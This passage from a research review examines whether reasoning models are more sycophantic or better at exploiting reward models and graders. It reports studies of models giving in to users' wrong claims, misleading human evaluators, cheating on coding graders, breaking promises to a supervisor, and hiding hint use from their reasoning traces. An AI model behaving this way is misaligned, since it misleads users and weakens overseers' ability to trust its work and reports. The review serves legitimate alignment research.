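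In single-message tests, the share of answers that switched to the user's claim ranged from 17% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 60% for Mistral Small 4. A flat statement worked best on average, at 58%, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority. When the user applied pressure only after the model had answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched more often (51% instead of 40%), while Grok 4.2 switched much less often (11% instead of 37%).

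Trace length did not reliably predict any of this. Its correlation with sycophancy was weak, positive for some models and negative for others. This is fairly weak evidence about the effect of a larger thinking budget, though, because Islam and colleagues did not vary the budget. A model may both write more and be easier to sway on questions it finds difficult. Extra thinking could then reduce sycophancy on any given question without producing a clear correlation across questions.

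Three language models judged each trace and answer separately. Sound reasoning followed by the user's wrong answer made up at most 0.5% of any model's responses. This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic conclusions often did not follow from the reasoning, but the newer models reason more capably, and the two groups looked for different things in the text. Islam and colleagues' judges also had the correct answer and the model's earlier, unpressured reasoning. An ordinary reader has neither, so a sycophantic trace that was obvious to the judges might still look convincing.

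The researchers also tested whether the reasoning determined the answer. For three of the models, they took questions on which the model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the model's reasoning with correct reasoning it had produced earlier, left the user's claim in place and let it answer again. This corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on the maths questions, but only 31.4% on the pathology questions.

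A maths answer depends on a chain of steps, so restoring the steps usually restores the answer. The pathology questions required a yes or no answer about an image, and the user's claim could still outweigh the model's reasoning. Reasoning can protect an answer only to the extent that the answer depends on it. Much of the advice people seek from chat models is probably closer to the pathology questions, because the same considerations can support several conclusions.

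### Wrong hints on arithmetic

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) reports that a stronger model can be more sycophantic on hard problems. Chang added a wrong hint to grade-school maths problems, with the user claiming to have worked out the answer and to be fairly sure of it. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-5.1 gave the hinted answer 8% of the time, while GPT-3.5 never did. GPT-5.1 still solved more of these problems than GPT-3.5 (76% vs. 43%).

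A difference of eight to zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Chang argues that giving in to a wrong hint takes ability, because a model has to construct a plausible path from its working to the wrong number. His description of the eight failures doesn't fit this argument well. GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hinted answer anyway. In the example he prints, it correctly counts 15 integers whose squares are below 50, rejects the hint of 7 and then outputs 7.

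That doesn't require rationalisation. A program also extracted the final number from each response, so some of these responses may simply have mentioned the hint last, which is worth checking. The comparison is between a stronger and a weaker model, both told to reason step by step and to trust their own verified result, so it doesn't show that more thinking makes a model give in more.

Chang's results on 500 easier problems are more directly relevant to reasoning. Compared with answering directly, prompting the models to think step by step raised the rate at which they gave the hinted answer from 68% to 87% for GPT-3.5 and from 44% to 54.5% for GPT-4o. The GPT-3.5 result is the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found on factual questions.

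The prompts may explain this conflict. Feng and colleagues' users suggested an answer and asked what the model thought, whereas Chang's users claimed to have done the calculation. Chang's step-by-step prompt also told the model to verify all premises, and the model might have treated the hint as one of them. The prompt also changed the model's assigned role from a helpful assistant to a "rigorous, helpful reasoner", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 20.5% to 6.5% with this prompt, which suggests that something besides ordinary reasoning affected its answers.

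The other results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Feng and colleagues varied whether a model reasoned, Islam and colleagues compared traces that happened to differ in length, and Chang compared two models of different strength on hard problems. Reasoning could help most models on factual questions even if the longest traces are no safer than shorter ones and a strong model sometimes repeats a hint it has rejected.

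Older tests may also miss sycophancy in newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates near zero for frontier models on probes like those of Sharma and colleagues, and attributes this to the limits of the test. Islam and colleagues' much higher rates support that explanation. *Narration-of-Thought* also compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a more structured method on posts by people who wanted their behaviour judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the poster's framing in 50% of cases with ordinary reasoning and in none with the structured method. The comparison used only about ten prompts, so it is weak evidence that the way a model reasons may matter as much as how long it reasons.

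### Making wrong answers convincing

A policy can also exploit a reward model by making its answers more convincing, whether or not they are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with human evaluators who had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, evaluators accepted the policies' answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

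Without being trained to deceive, the policies learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. These policies predate today's reasoning models, so a policy doesn't need extended thinking to learn this. Hurried human judgments like the evaluators' would make a poor gold reward, because more convincing wrong answers would score as an improvement.

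Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a reward model to make AI more persuasive. Almost 77,000 UK adults talked with AI models about political issues and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 of these conversations to serve as the reward model, predicting how much a reply would change someone's mind. In new conversations, the model being tested wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

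The table compares this method with other changes. Both effects are in percentage points. A language model with web access judged the claims' accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects replies (two Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
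| Telling the larger Llama to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Picking the best of 12 replies raised the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This took little optimisation, since the selection has a KL divergence of at most about 1.6, much less than reinforcement learning typically produces.

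The lost accuracy looks more like a by-product than the cause of the persuasion. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between persuasion and the number of false claims once they accounted for the total number of claims. They argue that models persuade mainly by giving more information, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. But selection by the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so the reward model probably selected for other things too.

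The reward model was meant to identify persuasive replies, and people did change their minds more, so in a narrow sense it wasn't exploited. Accuracy fell because the reward did nothing to preserve it. An ordinary reward model is meant to measure the quality of an answer, but if raters prefer answers that persuade them, training could also reduce accuracy.

For frontier models, selection added only about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference. If thinking makes replies more varied, selection might work better with a thinking model, but the experiments didn't compare models with thinking on and off.

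### Persuasion with thinking on and off

Comparing AI with people, or one model with another, can't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because the persuaders also differ in many other ways. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes the first comparison in four preregistered experiments, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) makes the second among recent models.

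Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Reasoning or Rambling?* by switching thinking on and off in the same models, although the audience was other language models. They had one model argue for a wrong answer to a factual question that another model had initially answered correctly, and measured how often the second model switched to that answer.

When the persuader did not share its trace, thinking had little consistent benefit. It lowered the success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking can introduce conflicting points into the argument. That seems plausible, since a model that reasons about a false claim may generate reasons to reject it. The hidden-trace condition best matches RLHF, where the reward model receives the answer but not the trace.

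Showing the trace to the other model raised the persuasion success rate by 21 points on average. When the researchers replaced the trace with other text, they found that most of this gain had little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

| Text shown with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No trace | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
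| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's trace on the same question | 32.4% |

Repeating the conclusion worked better than reasoning about it. If a reward model has the same weakness, a policy could exploit it without extended reasoning, by writing more and restating its point. A reasoning trace would help a policy in this way only if the reward model could read the trace during training.

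The persuaders in this experiment also had no chance to learn which arguments work, whereas a policy in training can learn this from thousands of scores. Private thinking might help more after such training, because the policy could then plan its arguments around what scores well.

Thinking had a clearer benefit for the model being persuaded. Turning it on reduced how often these models gave up a correct answer, by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning trace was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible. This fits the evidence that reasoning judges are harder, though not impossible, to exploit. If both the policy and its judge think, the judge may benefit more, at least on questions it can answer correctly on its own.

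## Evidence from laboratories' own reasoning models

Laboratories train much larger reasoning models, and for much longer, than the researchers who compared matched policies could. They have reported exploitation at that scale, but rarely with a non-thinking copy of the model for comparison, and many of the best-known cases involve programmed checks rather than learned reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek did train a large reasoning model against learned reward models and published some of what went wrong.

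### DeepSeek-R1's short dose of preference training

DeepSeek first trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, using only programmed checks of the model's answers and their format. It avoided neural reward models because its researchers had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. They also thought retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would take too much compute and complicate the process.

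R1 did train against reward models, but only briefly. Its last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. If the last stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 outputs per step, the policy wrote at most about 205,000 outputs while preference rewards were in use. The Llama policy that learned to mislead a reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment had written more than 700,000 outputs before its gold scores rose sharply.

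The reward model for helpfulness had the same architecture as R1, plus a layer that produced a score. It learned from 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by another model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers about the same length overall, so that the reward model would be less likely to favour longer answers.

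This reward model scored only the final answer. A second reward model, used for safety, also read the reasoning trace, so training on safety prompts could directly reward or punish the reasoning.

Despite the precautions, the learned helpfulness reward model was not safe to train against for long. The researchers published a plot from one training run in which the reward rises while the thinking policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

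The fall in Codeforces performance shows that training damaged an ability the reward model didn't measure, much as Bhaskar and colleagues' policies got worse at following precise instructions. The reward model's training prompts involved no hard reasoning, so little in them would have taught it to reward programming skill. The plot looks like Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves, but Codeforces isn't a gold reward for helpfulness, and people might still have preferred the later policy's answers to everyday questions.

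The released model does not seem to have this damage. The table compares the last intermediate version with the finished R1, so it covers the whole final stage.

| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
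| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 93.1 | 92.9 |

Instruction following improved, whereas it fell in all four of the thinking copies that Bhaskar and colleagues trained with GRPO. DeepSeek may have avoided this drop because it kept rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems throughout the stage, which would have protected skills that the helpfulness score didn't measure. But the large gains in chat may be somewhat inflated. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, and a policy that has learned to score well with one AI judge under those instructions will probably score well with another.

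DeepSeek's KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to where it started. The penalty was weak ($\beta=0.001$), and in earlier stages the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Resetting the reference limits how fast the policy can move from its starting point, but not how far. The short run of preference training was probably the more important safeguard against exploiting the reward model.

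DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that a large thinking policy can exploit a learned reward model soon enough that the developer has to cut training short. It doesn't show whether thinking made this happen sooner, because DeepSeek didn't train a non-thinking copy against the same reward model. The researchers blame the reward model, and they say that scaling up reinforcement learning is still an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where no reliable reward exists.

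### GPT-4o and the weight of user feedback

GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 is a useful contrast because the model answered without extended reasoning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable answers. The training almost certainly used a learned reward model, since users can't rate every answer that a policy writes in training and something has to predict their ratings.

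A modest change in the weights on reward signals can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering reply loses one point on the primary signal and gains two points on predicted user feedback. With hypothetical weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, so training encourages it. This can happen even if the policy gets no better at finding errors.

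The usual checks also missed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, then began a full rollback within days.

The update would have counted as an improvement if users' reactions in a short trial had been the gold reward. A comparison of thinking and non-thinking policies that used this gold reward could therefore miss sycophancy.

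OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, includes a rough comparison of thinking and non-thinking models. During training, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the non-thinking GPT-5 model was about a third as sycophantic as GPT-4o, and the thinking model was slightly less sycophantic still. The two GPT-5 models were trained differently, so thinking may not explain the small difference between them. The much larger drop from GPT-4o to the non-thinking model came without extended reasoning, so for sycophancy, what the reward penalises appears to matter more than whether the policy thinks.

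### Cheating on programmed checks

Most other public reports of reasoning models exploiting rewards come from coding and research tasks. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it searched the running software for the answer the grader had already calculated and returned that.

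On a larger set of mostly software tasks, the cheating rate was below 1%. METR suggested that the model may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function. A policy trained against a reward model has no such access to its grader.

The problem persists in newer models. Højmark and colleagues describe METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model using the same agent software.

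An agent that can submit several attempts and learn from each one gets feedback that a policy lacks while it thinks. This feedback could also help the agent find a reward model's errors. But METR's tests used programmed scoring and had no non-thinking version of either model, and the tests at different effort settings suggest that thinking has a mixed effect on this kind of cheating.

### Whether models aim at the grader

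A model can exploit a grader without being aware that the grader exists. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. A reward-seeker may even behave well. For example, it might decide not to write a program that fakes passing its tests, because a grader would probably notice.

A reward-seeking policy, which pursues whatever its grader rewards, could move quickly from exploiting one reward model's errors to exploiting another's. Reward-seeking is also hard to detect, because if the grader rewards what users want, a policy that seeks reward behaves just like one that aims to help users.

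Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which an automated code grader favored one style of programming and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favored the opposite. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both ordinary coding tasks.

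One of the styles was the use of list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, instead of loops. If $R$ is how often a copy uses comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(\text{grader prefers them, users don't})-R(\text{users prefer them, grader doesn't}).$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader over the second authority. The second authority is essential because, in early trials with only one authority, a model that learned of the grader's preference might reasonably have inferred that users shared it.

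To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. It also measured an average shift in behaviour towards the grader of 86 percentage points for a version that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards, compared with 33 for the original.

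The researchers then applied the method to checkpoints from one of o3's reinforcement learning runs, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The change was much smaller when the two authorities were users and OpenAI's leadership, or either of them and a fictional EU law. So the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

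Another test made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did with this belief, so it was already acting as though the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, possibly because both sets drew attention to honesty.

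The grader in the documents was the kind used in RLVR, not a reward model trained on preferences. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a chat model trained with RLHF might be more aware of what earns reward in conversation than in coding. All the o3 checkpoints wrote reasoning traces, so the trend could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from extended reasoning.

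The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no effect. o3 probably had far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, which might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

Another study, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, did find a change in the same family of models. It tracks how often the models say in their traces that they may be in a test. They did so more after learning from examples, much less after DPO, which trains on preferences, and more again after RLVR, which uses programmed checks. About three extra weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate. However, a model can notice a test without trying to please the grader, and it may stop mentioning something it still notices.

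In the closest experiment to a reward-seeker with a learned reward model, Anthropic researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 biases of reward models. Højmark and colleagues cite the original version of this work as showing that models that learn what reward models prefer then act on those preferences. A policy can therefore learn about some of a reward model's errors by reading about them instead of by trial and error. However, the full recipe had two further stages of training, so reading alone may not be enough to make a model exploit those errors.

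One of Højmark's co-workers thinks the contrastive method could also be used to study sycophancy, though Højmark and colleagues haven't tried this. Researchers could teach a model that a preference-based reward model rewards agreement while users want frank answers, then measure how often the trained model agrees with users' mistakes. Comparing matched thinking and non-thinking policies in this way, before and after RLHF, would test whether thinking makes a policy more inclined to aim for what a learned reward model rewards.

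### How selection could favour grader-seeking

Training can make a habit more common even if the reward never targets it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average value to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

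Consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\eta A}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $A$ is the output's advantage (how much better it scored than the others) and $\eta$ is a small step size. If a share $p$ of outputs has some trait, that share changes by about

$$\Delta p\approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait},A)=\eta\,p(1-p)\,g,$$

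where $g$ is the average advantage of outputs with the trait minus that of outputs without it. This is the same as adding about $\eta g$ to the log-odds of the trait at each step. The reason for the higher scores makes no difference. A reward model that never reads the trace can still make a policy think about graders more, provided that the answers written after such thoughts score higher on average.

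Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

The equation can also be used to estimate how far the thinking copy should have lagged in adopting the planted word "absolutely". Once the word was spreading, its log-odds rose by about 0.15 per step in both of Bhaskar and colleagues' copies. At that rate, the thinking copy should have been seven or eight steps behind, because it started out using the word less often. It was actually ahead, so unless that was luck, the word must have had a larger average advantage in the thinking copy's early answers.

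Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model.

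A simplified calculation illustrates the prediction. A hypothetical model receives 5,000 training updates, split evenly across its environments. One trick works in only one environment. The model starts out using it in one attempt in a thousand there, and each update in that environment adds 0.01 to the trick's log-odds. With five environments, that environment gets 1,000 updates and the trick reaches 96% of attempts there. With 50 environments, it gets 100 updates and the trick stays below 0.3%. A general strategy of working out what the current grader rewards gains from all 5,000 updates. If it starts at the same rate and each update adds only 0.002 to its log-odds, it still reaches 96% in either case.

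The calculation ignores competition between strategies and assumes that a trick learned in one environment doesn't help in others. It also assumes that the model can work out what each grader rewards. A policy can use its reasoning trace to do this, so varied training may favour reward-seeking more strongly in a policy that reasons. However, the framework's own prediction is about the variety of training, not about reasoning.

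The argument may lead to the opposite conclusion for RLHF. A policy that trains against a single reward model has the same grader for every prompt. If that reward model rewards flattery, flattery works on almost every prompt, and the policy gains little by reasoning about the grader each time. Reasoning about graders should help more when training mixes many reward models, rubrics and programmed checks, as training for current reasoning models often does.

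### Whether the visible reasoning causes the exploitation

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and colleagues, suggests that reinforcing thoughts about exploits can make a model exploit more often, even if every reinforced answer is honest. The researchers instructed a model to exploit the tests on coding problems and threw out every output that did so. They then trained the model on the remaining outputs, with the instruction removed from the prompts, and it exploited tests more often than before.

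They attribute this to the reasoning traces in the honest outputs, which still discussed exploits more than usual. This is a form of hitchhiking, because training meant to reinforce honest solutions also reinforced the way of thinking that came with them. The experiment used supervised training on filtered outputs and no learned reward model. But the same could happen in RLHF, where a trace in which the model considers flattering the user and decides against it gets full credit if the frank answer scores well.

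A model can exploit its reward without saying so in its reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions whose prompts contained hints pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its traces. The reward in this study was also a programmed rule.

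The simplest interpretation is that the model didn't need its trace to use the hints. Copying an answer from the prompt takes almost no reasoning, and neither does exploiting the loopholes that Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted. Visible reasoning could still matter for exploits that require planning, which this experiment didn't include. Alternatively, the trace may have helped the model settle on the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, for example by giving other reasons for that answer.

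Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning traces are an incomplete record. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the longer paper, these included episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

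Anthropic also intervened on Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so it was helping the model earn reward whether or not the trace mentioned the grader. They don't say whether the graders in these episodes were learned reward models or programs.

Turning off the written trace would therefore not necessarily stop a model from taking its grader into account. The experiments by Azarbal and Chen are compatible with this, because explicit thoughts about exploits could make exploitation more likely without being necessary for it. To measure how much the trace contributes, researchers could take a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model and replace its traces with ones that contain no reasoning about the exploit. If the final answers still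 contained the exploit, the policy would no longer depend on that reasoning to produce it, although the reasoning might have helped the policy find it originally.
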